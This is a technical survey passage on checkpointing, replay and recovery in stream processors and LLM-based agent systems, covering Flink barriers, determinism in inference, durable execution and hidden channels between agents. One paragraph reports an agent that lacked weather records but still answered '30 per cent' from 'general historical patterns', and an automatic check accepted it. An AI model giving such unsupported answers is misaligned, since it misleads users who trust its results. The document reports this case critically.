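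Finally, simulations and training runs have few effects outside the machine. They mostly write files that their own operators read, so delaying an output until the next checkpoint hardly matters. The pricing program Q, by contrast, answers questions that customers in other organisations send at any time, and a customer may already have ordered parts based on an answer that a rollback would undo.

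## Barrier snapshots and exactly-once results in stream processing

Stream processing systems, which handle jobs such as fraud detection, also use coordinated checkpoints, but their input never stops. *StreamGuard* (2026) points out that a stream has no natural safe point like the end of a simulation's time step, and that forcing one requires high-overhead synchronisation. Apache Flink, a widely used open-source stream processor, avoids the need for one by adapting Chandy and Lamport's markers.

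### Sources, operators and sinks

A *dataflow* is a graph of processes joined by one-way channels. *Sources* read records from outside, *operators* transform or combine them, and *sinks* deliver the results. Many operators have state, such as a running count. Each operator usually runs as several parallel copies that divide the data among them.

Recovery depends on *replayable* sources, which can read the same input again. They usually read from a durable log such as Apache Kafka, which keeps records in order and numbers them. A source's state is then little more than an *offset*, its position in the log. To roll back, the source returns to an earlier offset and reads from there.

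### How barriers divide the stream

Carbone, Fóra and colleagues (2015), in *Lightweight Asynchronous Snapshots for Distributed Dataflows*, call their algorithm *asynchronous barrier snapshotting*. It works as follows:

1. A coordinator periodically inserts a *barrier*, a special marker, at every source. Each source saves its offset and sends the barrier along all its outgoing channels.
2. When a barrier reaches an operator on one input, the operator stops reading that input and lets its records queue. It continues to read its other inputs. This wait is called *alignment*.
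3. Once a barrier has arrived on every input, the operator saves its state, sends the barrier along all its outputs and starts reading all its inputs again.
4. The global checkpoint is complete when every process has saved its state.

After a failure, every process restores its part of the last complete checkpoint, and the sources read on from their saved offsets.

The checkpoint contains no messages in transit. Suppose operator P sends records to operator Q. P sends the barrier as soon as it has saved its state, so every record it sent before saving is ahead of the barrier. Q reads all of these before it saves, so none is left in the channel. Q reads nothing from behind the barrier until it has saved, so there are no orphan messages either. This requires channels that preserve order, as does Chandy and Lamport's algorithm. In their algorithm, a process saves at the first marker and then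 records what is still arriving. A Flink operator saves at the last barrier, so it has nothing to record, but some of its inputs have to wait.

Carbone and colleagues compared barrier snapshots with stopping the whole dataflow for each snapshot, using a job that processed a billion records on ten machines. Each stop lasted one to two seconds, so frequent stops slowed the job considerably, while barriers slowed it much less.

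### A counter with two inputs

Suppose an operator counts orders from two websites, A and B. The barriers follow A's second order and B's third. B's channel is slower, so the records and barriers reach the operator in this sequence: a1, b1, a2, A's barrier, a3, a4, b2, b3, B's barrier. The operator then crashes. The correct total is 7.

After the restart, the sources use the saved offsets to resume at a3 and b4, so a3 and a4 arrive again. The table shows what happens under four ways of saving the count.

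| What the counter does | Saved count | Saved messages | Total after replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back a3 and a4 until B's barrier arrives, then saves | 5 | none | 7 |
| Keeps counting until B's barrier arrives, then saves | 7 | none | 9 |
| Saves at A's barrier | 3 | none | 5 |
| Saves at A's barrier and adds b2 and b3 to the checkpoint | 3 | b2, b3 | 7 |

Without alignment, the counter counts a3 and a4 twice. They are orphan messages because the saved count includes them but A's saved offset comes before them. Saving at the first barrier instead loses b2 and b3, which are in transit.

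Flink users can switch off alignment and accept duplicates, which gives *at-least-once* processing. *From Aligned to Unaligned Checkpoints* (Heise and Ewen, 2020) advises most users against this, because even a simple count is wrong if it includes a record twice.

### Loops

Some dataflows send results back to an earlier operator. For instance, a program that finds every place reachable by a set of roads feeds each newly reached place back in to look for further roads. With the basic algorithm, an operator in such a loop would wait forever for a barrier that can't arrive until the operator sends one.

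Carbone and colleagues therefore identify the channels that close a loop and treat them separately. An operator with such a channel copies its state as soon as the barriers have arrived on its other inputs, then sends the barrier on. It applies Chandy and Lamport's rule only to the loop channel, recording everything that arrives there until the barrier comes back round. The checkpoint consists of the copied state and the recorded input, which the operator processes first after a restart.

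### Unaligned checkpoints

Barriers travel in the same queues as the records. In a healthy dataflow they align within milliseconds, according to Heise and Ewen. But when an operator is slow, its queues fill up and the processes before it slow down too, an effect called *backpressure*. The barriers have to wait in the full queues, so checkpoints take longest, and may time out, when the system is under the most strain.

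Since version 1.11, Flink has also offered *unaligned checkpoints*, which correspond to the last row of the table. The barrier overtakes queued records, which would normally make the snapshot inconsistent, but Flink prevents this by saving those records in the checkpoint.

The time an unaligned checkpoint takes hardly depends on how fast the records are moving, but the system has more data to write and reload. Apache Flink's *Checkpointing under backpressure* advises against unaligned checkpoints if writing to storage is already the bottleneck. Users can set a time limit, such as 30 seconds, so that a checkpoint starts as aligned and becomes unaligned only if it exceeds the limit. Even an unaligned barrier has to wait for the operator to finish its current record.

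Flink keeps alignment for some channels, such as those that send the same rule changes to every copy of a fraud detector. All the copies should hold the same rules, so Flink saves the rules of only one copy and restores them to all. Without alignment, the saved rules might already include a change that is still waiting in another copy's saved queue, and that copy would apply it again after the restore.

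### Exactly-once state and exactly-once effects

Restoring a consistent checkpoint and replaying the sources gives *exactly-once state*. The restored state reflects every record before the saved offsets and none after them, and the sources supply the rest. Operators may process a record twice, but the rollback discards the first result, so the state reflects the record once.

Unlike message logging, recovery from a barrier snapshot does not require deterministic operators, because all the processes roll back and none keeps a message from the abandoned run.

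A rollback does not undo messages already sent outside the system. If the counter sends a confirmation email for each order, the customers who placed orders a3 and a4 may each receive two. *Exactly-once effects* therefore need more than a consistent checkpoint, and there are two common ways to get them.

An *idempotent* sink performs writes that have the same result however often it repeats them. Setting a database field to 7 is idempotent, while adding 1 to it is not. During recovery, a reader may see the field go from 7 back to 6 and then to 7 again, but the final value is correct.

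The replay must also overwrite what the first run wrote. Suppose the first customer to order gets a prize, and the sink stores one row per winner under the customer's name. If A's order arrives first in the original run but B's arrives first in the replay, the database ends up with two winners. This happens even though each write is idempotent, because the result depends on the order of arrival and so is not deterministic.

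A sink can instead commit in two phases, if the external system supports transactions. Nowojski and Winters (2018), in *An Overview of End-to-End Exactly-Once Processing in Apache Flink*, date Flink's general support for such sinks to version 1.4.0, released in December 2017. As Confluent, a company built around Kafka, describes the procedure, checkpointing is the first phase and committing the second:

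1. The sink writes its results into an open transaction, which readers of committed data cannot see. When the barrier arrives, it finishes writing and reports that it is ready to commit.
2. Once every process has saved its state, the coordinator tells the sinks to commit.

If a process fails before the checkpoint is complete, the sink abandons the transaction and the replay produces the results again. If it fails afterwards, the restarted sink has to find and commit the transaction. This is output commit with a global checkpoint, so if checkpoints start every ten seconds, it may take more than ten seconds before anybody can read a result.

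The external system must also keep a prepared transaction open for as long as recovery takes. Kafka did not guarantee this, because it aborted transactions that stayed open past a timeout so that a lost writer could not block readers forever. If Flink took too long to restart, Kafka discarded results that the checkpoint recorded as delivered, and the sources did not replay the records that produced them. A design proposal for Apache Flink described this data loss as a long-standing issue. A very long timeout made the loss less likely but did not rule it out.

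A sink that is neither idempotent nor transactional, such as one that sends emails through an ordinary mail server, cannot guarantee exactly-once effects. Waiting for the checkpoint to finish before sending does not solve the problem, because the sink still has to record that it has sent the email. If it crashes between the two steps, the email is sent again after the restart if the sink sends before recording, or never sent if it records first.

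### Testing three protocols on one engine

Nearly all production systems with exactly-once state use coordinated checkpoints, but the reasons were mostly anecdotal until *CheckMate* (Siachamis, Psarakis and colleagues, 2024) compared the alternatives. It tested aligned coordinated checkpoints, uncoordinated checkpoints with message logs, and the refined protocol of Hélary and his co-authors, which adds forced checkpoints. All three ran on a research engine called Styx, because Flink depends so heavily on coordination that it would have needed an almost complete rewrite.

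Four of the test programs came from NexMark, a benchmark based on an auction site. One converted bids, one counted bids, and two joined records about people and auctions in different ways. A fifth program searched for reachable points in a changing network, a task that creates a loop. Each run lasted 60 seconds, and most included one failure.

Coordinated checkpoints performed best when data was evenly spread. On three of the four auction programs, the system with coordinated checkpoints handled as many records as it did with no checkpoints, until the number of workers reached 70. With uncoordinated checkpoints, it handled around 10 per cent fewer records than with coordinated ones. The protocol with forced checkpoints sometimes handled less than half as many records as the system without checkpoints, mainly because it attached so much information to each message.

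| | Coordinated | Uncoordinated | With forced checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message data with 50 workers, compared with no checkpoints | 1.00× | 1.00–1.01× | 2.49–2.58× |
| Checkpoints saved, most complex join, 50 workers | 2,000 | 2,399 | 2,517 |
| Share of these classed as invalid | 0% | 3% | 4% |
| Restart time with 100 workers | shortest | up to 10 times longer | up to 10 times longer |

The uncoordinated protocols restarted slowly because they had to fetch and prepare logged messages. Finding the recovery line took hardly any time. Full recovery, which includes catching up with the waiting input, took about 10 seconds under all three protocols for the simplest program with 10 workers. But on average across the programs, the coordinated protocol recovered much faster than the other two.

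The ranking changed when the data was skewed so that 10 to 30 per cent of the records concerned a few popular items. The workers handling those items fell behind and passed their barriers on late, and downstream operators blocked their other inputs while waiting for those barriers. At the lower of two loads, each increase in skew raised the median delay under coordinated checkpoints at least tenfold, while the other two protocols kept delays fairly low. After a failure, all three restarted at similar speeds, but with 20 or 30 per cent skew none recovered fully before the run ended.

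Siachamis and colleagues conclude that researchers should try to improve uncoordinated checkpoints, but they did not test unaligned checkpoints, which address the same delays. *CheckCo* (2026), a load-balancing method for Flink, reduces the skew itself. It collects counts from the operators just before each barrier and saves them with the checkpoint, so that it can rebuild its routing after a failure. *CheckCo* also cites work by Mei and colleagues on Flink 2.0, whose new way of storing state shortened checkpoints by up to 94 per cent compared with version 1.20.

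No domino effect appeared in any of the tests. It was impossible in the four auction programs because their messages never flow in a loop. Without a loop, no zigzag path can return to the process where it started, so these programs cannot have useless checkpoints and did not need forced checkpoints to prevent them. The 2 to 4 per cent of checkpoints classed as invalid in three of these programs were therefore presumably too recent for the recovery line, rather than permanently unusable.

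The network program is the only real test of the domino effect. In that test, the uncoordinated protocol lost 1.4 per cent of its checkpoints, slightly fewer than the protocol with forced checkpoints. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one program on 5 and 10 workers, with one failure 48 seconds into each run. The aligned protocol could not run this program because the program contains a loop, and the comparison did not include the version for loops by Carbone and colleagues.

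### Replying before the checkpoint

The engine used in these tests has since become Styx, a system for online transactions (Psarakis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025). A transaction might reserve a hotel room and a flight together, using functions that call each other and so create loops. Styx runs transactions in small batches, by default lasting a millisecond or containing up to 1,000 transactions. It saves its state at the end of a batch, when no function is waiting for another. This is a safe point, like the one between two steps of a simulation, so Styx needs neither barriers nor saved channel contents, even with loops.

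Styx also avoids the long wait for output commit. It reads its input from a durable log and puts transactions in an order that it can reproduce exactly after a crash. The replay therefore gives the same results, so Styx can reply to a client before saving the state behind the reply. After a crash, it reads its output log to see which transactions it has already answered and does not answer them again. When Psarakis and colleagues restarted one of four workers during a test with 3,000 transactions a second, replies took up to about 2.5 seconds, including about a second to detect the failure.

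Early replies make determinism necessary again. The client keeps the old answer after a rollback, so re-execution must produce the same one, and Styx therefore requires deterministic functions. Psarakis and colleagues plan to support random numbers and calls to external systems by logging the results, as message logging does. Each external call would carry a key logged in advance, and the external system would have to recognise a repeated key and not act on it twice.

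## Replaying agents built on language models

Styx can reply to a client before saving its state because its functions are deterministic, but an agent that restarts from an old checkpoint may send different messages from the ones it sent before. Message logging can prevent this if the agent satisfies piecewise determinism, so the system must record everything that could make a second run differ.

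### Where two runs can differ

An agent combines a language model with an ordinary program. The program builds the model's input, carries out the tool calls the model requests and adds the results to the next input. Suppose the pricing program Q is now an agent. When P asks for a price, Q's model requests a look-up in the price list and then writes an answer. A second run could differ for several reasons:

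- The model gives each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) a probability, and the software normally picks one at random. At a *temperature* of zero, it always picks the likeliest.
- Small rounding differences can change which token is likeliest.
- The price list may have changed, or a website may refuse a repeated request.
- The program may put the current date or time in the model's input.
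- Messages from P and R may arrive in a different order.
- The provider may have changed the model behind a name, or withdrawn it. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, could report only the model name they had requested, because their records did not confirm which provider or revision had answered.

The rounding differences arise because a computer rounds the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests from several users together in a *batch*, and the order of the additions depends on the batch size. The server's load can therefore affect an agent's output.

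Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies changes in the batch of requests that a server processes together as the main reason why models give varying answers at temperature zero. A server normally gives identical results for an identical batch, but an individual user sees varying results because the other users' requests vary. A common explanation had been that parallel processor cores finish in an unpredictable order, which would make results vary even for identical batches.

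The lab gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Rounding differences also have causes other than batching. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with one request per batch in which the default software for one part of the model still gave varying results. At the 280th token, one score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the ranking of two tokens and changed the rest of the text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and version of GPUs also affect responses.

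A different tool call changes what the agent does, whereas different wording may be harmless. Qi and colleagues tested 188 queries and found that two, about 1 per cent, led to a different tool call when only the batch changed. If every call carried the same independent risk, a run of 65 calls would have an even chance of at least one change.

### Making the model repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab wrote *batch-invariant* software, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a timing test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 texts took 42 seconds with the software, compared with 26 seconds without it.

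Later systems reduced this overhead. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent, compared with the lab's 62 per cent. SGLang also lets each request carry its own random seed, so sampling is repeatable even above temperature zero. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead of its batch-invariant software as minimal.

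In many systems, however, one user's need for determinism slows every user's requests. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single such request could cut its batch's throughput by 56 per cent. LLM-42 instead generates text with the ordinary fast software, checks it and rolls back any part that differs from the reproducible result. *CoRun* (2026) keeps mostly ordinary software but pads batches to a fixed shape. Qi and colleagues fix the shape only where it affects the requests that need determinism, and report more than twice the throughput of the batch-invariant mode in vLLM, a widely used inference program. Their guarantee does not cover changes in batch size.

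A mode described as deterministic may still give varying results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested two such modes in vLLM and two in SGLang, another inference program. With a Llama model, three of the four gave identical scores in every test. With a Gemma model, all four showed differences, for example when the server split a long prompt into different pieces. A difference in scores does not always change the chosen token. Qin and colleagues' own engine passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and they supply machine-checked proofs that it is deterministic, but it is slower than the ordinary modes.

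These guarantees apply to a fixed model and a fixed installation. They do not help if the provider replaces the model, and a customer who uses a model over the internet usually can't choose the server's software.

### Recording replies as determinants

The system can recover an agent even if its model is not repeatable, by recording each reply and returning the recorded text during replay, just as it can return a recorded clock reading. Any variation from sampling, rounding or model changes is then part of one nondeterministic event, the arrival of the reply, and the recorded text is its determinant. Replay works even if the provider has withdrawn the model. The system can record tool results and messages from other agents in the same way.

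The program around the model still has to be deterministic. Given the same replies, it must build the same next request. SymTrace, the recording system built by Luan and colleagues, checks this during replay by comparing the content and position of each request with the record, and it stops at the first mismatch.

This check catches some of the errors that replay would otherwise miss. Suppose Q's program includes the time of day in the model's input, but the system did not record the clock reading. On replay the request differs from the recorded one, so SymTrace stops. If the program instead uses the time only to add an evening surcharge after the last model call, the check misses the difference because it doesn't appear in any later request to the model or a tool.

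With several agents, a record of who depended on whom isn't enough because it may allow several orders of events, so SymTrace also records the order it observed. It uses this order only to check the replay and leaves scheduling to the agents' own framework, so the replay can also stop if the framework schedules the agents differently.

### Durable execution

*Durable execution engines* apply the same idea to programs that may run for days or years. In Temporal, one such engine, programmers put the sequence of steps in *workflow* code, which must be deterministic. They put everything that interacts with the outside world, including model calls, in *activities*. The engine records the result of each activity in Event History. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Go SDK* explains what happens after a crash:

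1. The engine runs the workflow code again, from the beginning if necessary.
2. When the code requests an activity that has already finished, the engine matches the request against the history and returns the recorded result.
3. Once it has passed the point of the crash, the engine runs activities for real again.

If Q's machine crashes just before Q sends its answer, a new machine can read the model's look-up request, the price and the model's answer from the history. It then sends the same answer without calling the model again. This is a form of pessimistic logging, because the engine records each result before the workflow uses it.

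A crash can occur after an action is performed but before it is recorded. Temporal's *Activity Definition* warns that the engine then runs the activity again. A repeated model call may return a different reply, but this causes no inconsistency because the workflow has not used the first one. If an order to a supplier is repeated, the supplier may deliver the parts twice, so such activities need to be idempotent. Temporal also suggests dividing work into smaller activities, so that a retry repeats less of it.

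Temporal's guidance for its durable engine requires only workflow code to be deterministic. It recommends placing model calls in activities because the same prompt may produce different responses. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) states instead that durable engines forbid nondeterministic activities, and treats determinism as an assumption that fits agents poorly.

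### What the record leaves out

A recorded tool result contains what the agent read, which may not include everything the tool changed. Suppose a coding agent runs a shell command that converts a price list, writes the result to a new file and prints "done". The record contains only the command and "done". If the machine is lost, replay on another machine returns "done" but doesn't create the file. Running the command again might not recreate the same file, for example if the command downloads data that has since changed.

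*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves the agent's files as well as recording every model call and tool call. After each call, it stores the state of the agent's workspace in a version-control repository outside that workspace. To go back to an earlier point, it replays the recorded results up to that point, restores the matching files without rerunning the commands, and then makes a live model call.

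AgentRewind can't undo network requests, calls to external services or changes to programs running outside the workspace. It also doesn't restore some things inside the workspace, including empty directories and most file permissions. If the workspace is a version-controlled project, rewinding restores the files but leaves the agent's commits in the project's history.

How a replay should treat a change in a remote service depends on what has happened to the service. If only Q crashes, the supplier still has Q's order, so returning the recorded confirmation is correct. If a developer replays the run against a test service that has been reset, the confirmation refers to an order that does not exist. Luan and colleagues therefore require that later steps do not rely on a missing change. If they do, the developer must restore the service or safely repeat the change.

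### Replaying a crash or retrying a mistake

A faithful replay after a crash preserves everything that other agents have received. If the agent made a wrong decision, replay has to stop just before the mistake, as with any message log, and the model has to answer again.

The model may repeat the mistake if its input is the same. Before the agent goes back, AgentRewind has it write a note about what it tried and what failed, then adds the note to the model's input. Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 engineering tasks with GPT-5.4. The agent completed 62.2 per cent of the tasks when it always continued from its current state, 78.0 per cent when it restarted from the beginning with notes from earlier attempts, and 87.8 per cent when it could return to any checkpoint. Restarting with notes therefore produced more than half of the improvement without using intermediate checkpoints.

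When one of several agents is replayed, it can give a different answer and orphan a process that acted on the earlier one. If P has ordered a part at 40 euros and Q now quotes 45, P has to be rolled back or told about the correction. *DART* (2026) makes a related distinction between a restore that is mechanically possible and one that is still valid, given what later steps rely on.

Many external services prevent duplicate actions by recognising repeated requests. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, found that this protection can fail after a restore, because the agent generates a slightly different request and the service treats it as new and may perform the same action twice. The usual advice to make tool calls safe to retry assumes that the retry is identical.

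An engine that has recorded the model's reply can repeat the original request exactly, so the service can recognise it as a repeat. If the system instead returns to a checkpoint from before the reply and asks the model again, the new request may differ, and the service could carry out the action twice. Zheng and colleagues propose logging irreversible actions. If a new request means the same as a logged one, the system would return the recorded result. If the meaning differs, the system would block the request until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of the run. They have not implemented this, and the language model that would compare the requests could misjudge them.

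### Repairs that come from resampling

Developers often test a fix for an agent by rerunning the whole task. Luan and colleagues examined whether a successful rerun shows that the fix worked. They ran 200 web tasks on each of three multi-agent frameworks, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, and collected 536 failures. All the runs used the same model name at temperature zero.

They first tried to reproduce each failure three times. A complete rerun produced the same failure in 68 per cent of attempts. Replaying the recorded steps before the failure and then continuing live raised this to 81 per cent. Most replays reused only two or three steps, and in those cases the advantage over a rerun was about 10 percentage points. It rose to 26 points when at least nine steps were reusable. The live part could still vary, and in one case identical replays led to three different unsupported answers. A language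 model judged whether two failures were the same, and a manual check of 72 of its judgements confirmed 64.

Successful runs also often failed when repeated. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 39 failed at least once, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. A single success after a change to the agent is therefore weak evidence that the change helped.

They then compared six ways of repairing the 536 failures.

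| Method | Maximum attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Run the whole task again | 3 | 6.90% |
| Run it again after the agents review their failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Run it again with advice from a separate critic | 3 | 3.73% |
| Replay up to the last step, then continue live | 1 | 1.31% |
| Replay up to a random step, then continue live | 1 | 3.73% |
| Replay up to a suspicious step, then continue live with specific guidance | 1 | 20.15% |

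Reflection and criticism did no better than running the task again, which suggests that their successes came mainly from resampling. The last method did much better than replay to a random step, so resampling alone does not explain its result. The experiment does not separate the benefit of choosing the right step from the benefit of the guidance.

"Repaired" means only that the benchmark's automatic check accepted the final answer. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The agent did not find the necessary weather records in either the failed run or the rerun. In the rerun it still answered 30 per cent, saying that it had relied on general historical patterns, and the check accepted the answer. The 20 per cent repaired by the best method may include similar cases.

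## Shared files and other channels that carry no tracked message

All the methods for finding orphans need a record of who sent what to whom, but agents that share a folder can influence each other without leaving one. Suppose the pricing agent Q misreads the price list and writes "40 euros" in a shared file at time 3. P reads the file at 5 and orders the part at 8. Somebody notices the mistake, and the recovery system returns Q to its checkpoint from time 2. P has received no message from Q, so its dependency vector still has a 0 for Q, and P carries on with the wrong price.

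Restoring the file along with Q does not correct P, which already has the wrong price in its context. If the recovery system does not restore the file, the next agent to open it will read the wrong price too. The file is a *hidden channel*, a way for one process to influence another without a message that the recovery system tracks.

### A telephone call, a factory database and a fire

Lamport pointed out the problem in the 1978 paper that defined the happened-before relation. In his example, a person issues request A on one computer, then telephones a friend in another city, who issues request B on a different computer. The system may order B before A, because the call happened outside it. No method based only on events inside the system can prevent this.

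Lamport offered two remedies. The caller can pass on A's timestamp, and the friend can ask the system to give B a later one, which makes the users responsible for the order. Alternatively, the computers can use closely synchronised physical clocks. Let μ be a time shorter than any influence needs to travel between two processes, ε the largest difference between two clocks, and κ the largest error in a clock's rate. The receiver's clock starts at most ε behind the sender's and advances by at least (1 − κ)μ while the influence travels. The timestamps are therefore in the right order if

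ε ≤ (1 − κ)μ.

If a telephone call between events A and B takes at least ten seconds, clocks that agree to within nine seconds will give A the earlier timestamp. Clocks help less with recovery than with ordering, because timestamps don't show which later events depended on A. A recovery system that had only timestamps and needed to undo A would have to roll back everything that happened after it, anywhere in the system.

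*Understanding the Limitations of Causally and Totally Ordered Communication* (Cheriton and Skeen, 1993) criticises communication systems that deliver messages in happened-before order. The first of its four objections concerns hidden channels. In one example, two copies of a factory's control program share a database. One copy records an instruction to start processing a batch, the other then records an instruction to stop, and each announces its update. The two copies influenced each other only through the database, so the communication system treats their announcements as concurrent and can deliver them in the wrong order. A client may then conclude that the batch is still running.

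A physical event such as a fire can also be a hidden channel. A furnace controller reports a fire, a monitoring program reports that the fire is out, and then the controller reports a second fire. If the monitoring program's report arrives last, the receiver wrongly concludes that nothing is burning. Delivering all messages to everyone in the same order does not prevent this mistake, because that order may also put the monitoring program's report last.

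Cheriton and Skeen acknowledged that a hidden channel could also leak unfinished changes out of a database transaction. In their experience this hardly ever caused problems, because computers communicate much faster than the people and machines around them. They made an exception for very long transactions, in which users might have to resolve inconsistencies themselves. An agent's task can last minutes or hours, so agents may usually fall under this exception.

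In *A Response to Cheriton and Skeen's Criticism*, Birman said that Cheriton and Skeen had treated Isis, an ordered-delivery system, unfairly. He argued that they had separated message ordering from the failure handling and group membership that Isis combines with it. He considered ordered delivery useful despite outside channels, as a baseline to which programmers can add stronger guarantees. Cheriton and Skeen had also invoked the end-to-end principle, which places application-specific functions at the ends of a network. According to notes on the debate from MIT CSAIL (2013), people often misapply this principle.

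Birman's defence is more convincing for ordinary communication than for recovery. Covering most dependencies still simplifies programming, but one unrecorded dependency is enough to leave an orphan running after a rollback.

### Treating a file as a process

Cheriton and Skeen's remedy was to give each database record a version number. A client that receives "stopped, version 8" before "started, version 7" can then put the two in order.

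Recovery can treat each shared object as a process. This fits Lamport's paper, which describes the memory units of a single computer as separate processes. A file F then has its own state and entry in the dependency vectors. Writing to the file counts as a message to F that creates a new version, and reading it counts as a message from F that carries the current version.

In the example, suppose Q writes the price in its interval 3. With entries in the order P, Q, F, the file's vector becomes (0, 3, 1). When P reads the file, P's vector becomes (1, 3, 1). If Q then returns to interval 2, the 3 in both vectors shows that F and P are orphans. F returns to its previous version, and P returns to a state it had before reading the file.

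Two refinements prevent unnecessary rollbacks. A request to read should not count as a message that changes F. Otherwise F, and every later reader, would depend on every process that had ever opened the file. The system should also distinguish blind writes from read-modify-writes, as *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does. A *blind write* sets the contents regardless of what was there before, while a *read-modify-write* builds on the existing contents. If a third agent, R, replaces the whole file with a list from another source, the new version does not depend on Q, but if R only adds a line, the new version still contains Q's price.

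*Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) applies a similar scheme to documents that agents share, though to save money rather than to recover from errors. If five agents each receive an 8,192-token plan at each of 50 steps, they read 2,048,000 tokens, most of them unchanged. To avoid this, the paper adapts a method that processors use to keep their memory caches consistent. When one agent changes a document, the system marks the other agents' copies as invalid, and each agent fetches the new version only when it next needs the document. In simulations, this saved 84 to 95 per cent of the tokens, and it saved least when agents changed documents most often.

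These fetches and invalidations would give a recovery system the record it needs. However, marking a copy invalid prevents an agent from using it again but does not undo conclusions the agent has already drawn from it.

### Following dependencies through the operating system

A shell command can start programs that open files the agent never named. The operating system handles these accesses, so it can record them without the agent's help. *Speculative Execution in a Distributed File System* (Nightingale, Chen and Flinn, 2005) describes Speculator, a modified Linux kernel that takes this approach.

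Speculator let a program continue before a remote file server had replied. It first saved a checkpoint of the program and guessed the reply. If the guess was wrong, it returned the program to the checkpoint.

In the meantime, the program might have written a file, sent data through a pipe (a channel between two programs) or sent a signal to another program. Speculator recorded that the affected object depended on the guess and kept a log for undoing the change. Any process that then used the object also came to depend on the guess, so if the guess was wrong, Speculator rolled back every process it had influenced. Output to the screen or the network had to wait until the server confirmed the guess.

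On two standard types of file-system benchmark, Speculator made NFS, a widely used network file system, about twice as fast over a local network and about ten times as fast over a long-distance one. It did not track dependencies through memory that several processes could write to, and made processes wait instead.

Speculator needed its logs only until the server replied, but undoing an agent's mistake could require logs that go back hours. The method would also overstate how much information had reached the agent. If a test suite opens a thousand files and prints "passed", the method would record the agent as depending on all thousand, although its model received only that one word.

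### The footprint of an agent's task

*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) proposes recording dependencies between agents' tasks. A task's *footprint* is everything it reads or writes, including the agent's own context and files, the coordinating program's plan, and outside systems such as databases. Two tasks conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes. A schedule is *conflict-ordered* if it puts every pair of conflicting tasks in a definite order.

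An agent decides what to read as it works, so nobody can list its footprint in advance. Mraz and colleagues suggest recording everything the agent observes through its task instructions and tool calls. If a task fails, the system could then undo that task's writes and the tasks that read them, while unrelated tasks continue.

To see what happens without such records, they gave four coding tasks to agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They compared running the subtasks one at a time with several ways of running them in parallel, and averaged results over five runs.

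| Task | Information available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix a pattern-matching bug | Diagnosis and a list of files to change | Later agents repaired earlier faults even without coordination, up to 2.4 times faster and about 26% cheaper |
| 2. Fix a mathematical error | Symptoms only | Every planner produced a defective plan |
| 3. Fix a fault in merging media objects | Symptoms and a limited diagnosis | Every planner produced a defective plan |
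| 4. Remove an obsolete argument from Django, a web framework | A plan written by people | Correct one at a time, but faulty in parallel until the planner repaired the plan |

In Task 4, the plan puts the tasks in the right order but misses a dependency. One agent removes the argument and a related attribute from Django's core, and then three others update different packages. One of those packages still uses the deleted attribute in its debugging code, but the plan does not record this dependency, and the fault appears only in the final tests. Two agents also write to the same test file. When the system merges their changes, one agent's test setup replaces the other's, and the tests pass without checking what they should.

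Running this task's subtasks in parallel, in their planned order, took about 40 per cent less time than running them one at a time, but produced the wrong result. Mraz and colleagues then gave the failed plan back to the planner, which identified the missing dependencies. The repaired plan succeeded with both models, with similar token use. It was 1.23 times as fast as sequential execution, which is about 19 per cent less time, so roughly half of the original saving remained.

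The speed-up comes from a single task and does not count the failed run that exposed the missing dependencies. If the tests passed, a planner could not learn about the overwritten test setup from a failed run. A stronger model may not solve the problem either. These faults were about as common when Opus carried out Haiku's plans as when Haiku did. The experiment makes a good case for recording dependencies, but Mraz and colleagues have so far only outlined a system to record them automatically.

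### Notifying an agent that its information has changed

CoAgent, a system built by Lyu and colleagues, requires each tool to declare which objects it reads and writes, and tracks these footprints while agents run. When a write changes something that another agent has read, the system can notify that agent. The agent then uses its model to determine whether the change matters and, if so, corrects only the affected work.

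In one test, agent A had to repair every service that was running a faulty software version, and agent B had to create a trial copy of one of those services. B read the service's software version before A repaired the service, and A listed the services before B's copy existed. Both agents reported success, but the copy ran the faulty version. Giving each agent its own objects to write to would not have prevented this, because A and B never wrote to the same object.

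With CoAgent, B received a notification when A repaired the original service. B then changed the version in its copy and kept the rest of its work. The run took 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when the agents worked one after the other.

Notifications alone can cause an endless loop. Suppose one agent has to set x to half of y, and another has to set y to half of x. Each correction changes what the other agent has read, so both keep correcting. CoAgent therefore puts the agents in a fixed order before they start and notifies each agent only of changes made by earlier ones. This order is similar to virtual time in Time Warp. If a write arrives out of order, CoAgent can undo the later writes with inverse actions that their tools prepared beforehand. A call to a tool with no inverse, such as one that makes a payment, has to wait until all earlier agents have finished.

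Lyu and colleagues compared CoAgent with two standard database methods on ten pairs of tasks, running each pair ten times. With *locking*, an agent blocks others from changing what it has read or using what it has written. With *optimistic control*, agents don't block each other, but an agent has to start again if its information has gone out of date.

| Method | Speed compared with one agent after the other | Token cost | Main problem |
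|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | about 1.5× | about the same | Only 13% of trials gave a correct result |
| Locking | 1.04× | higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 restarts per trial |
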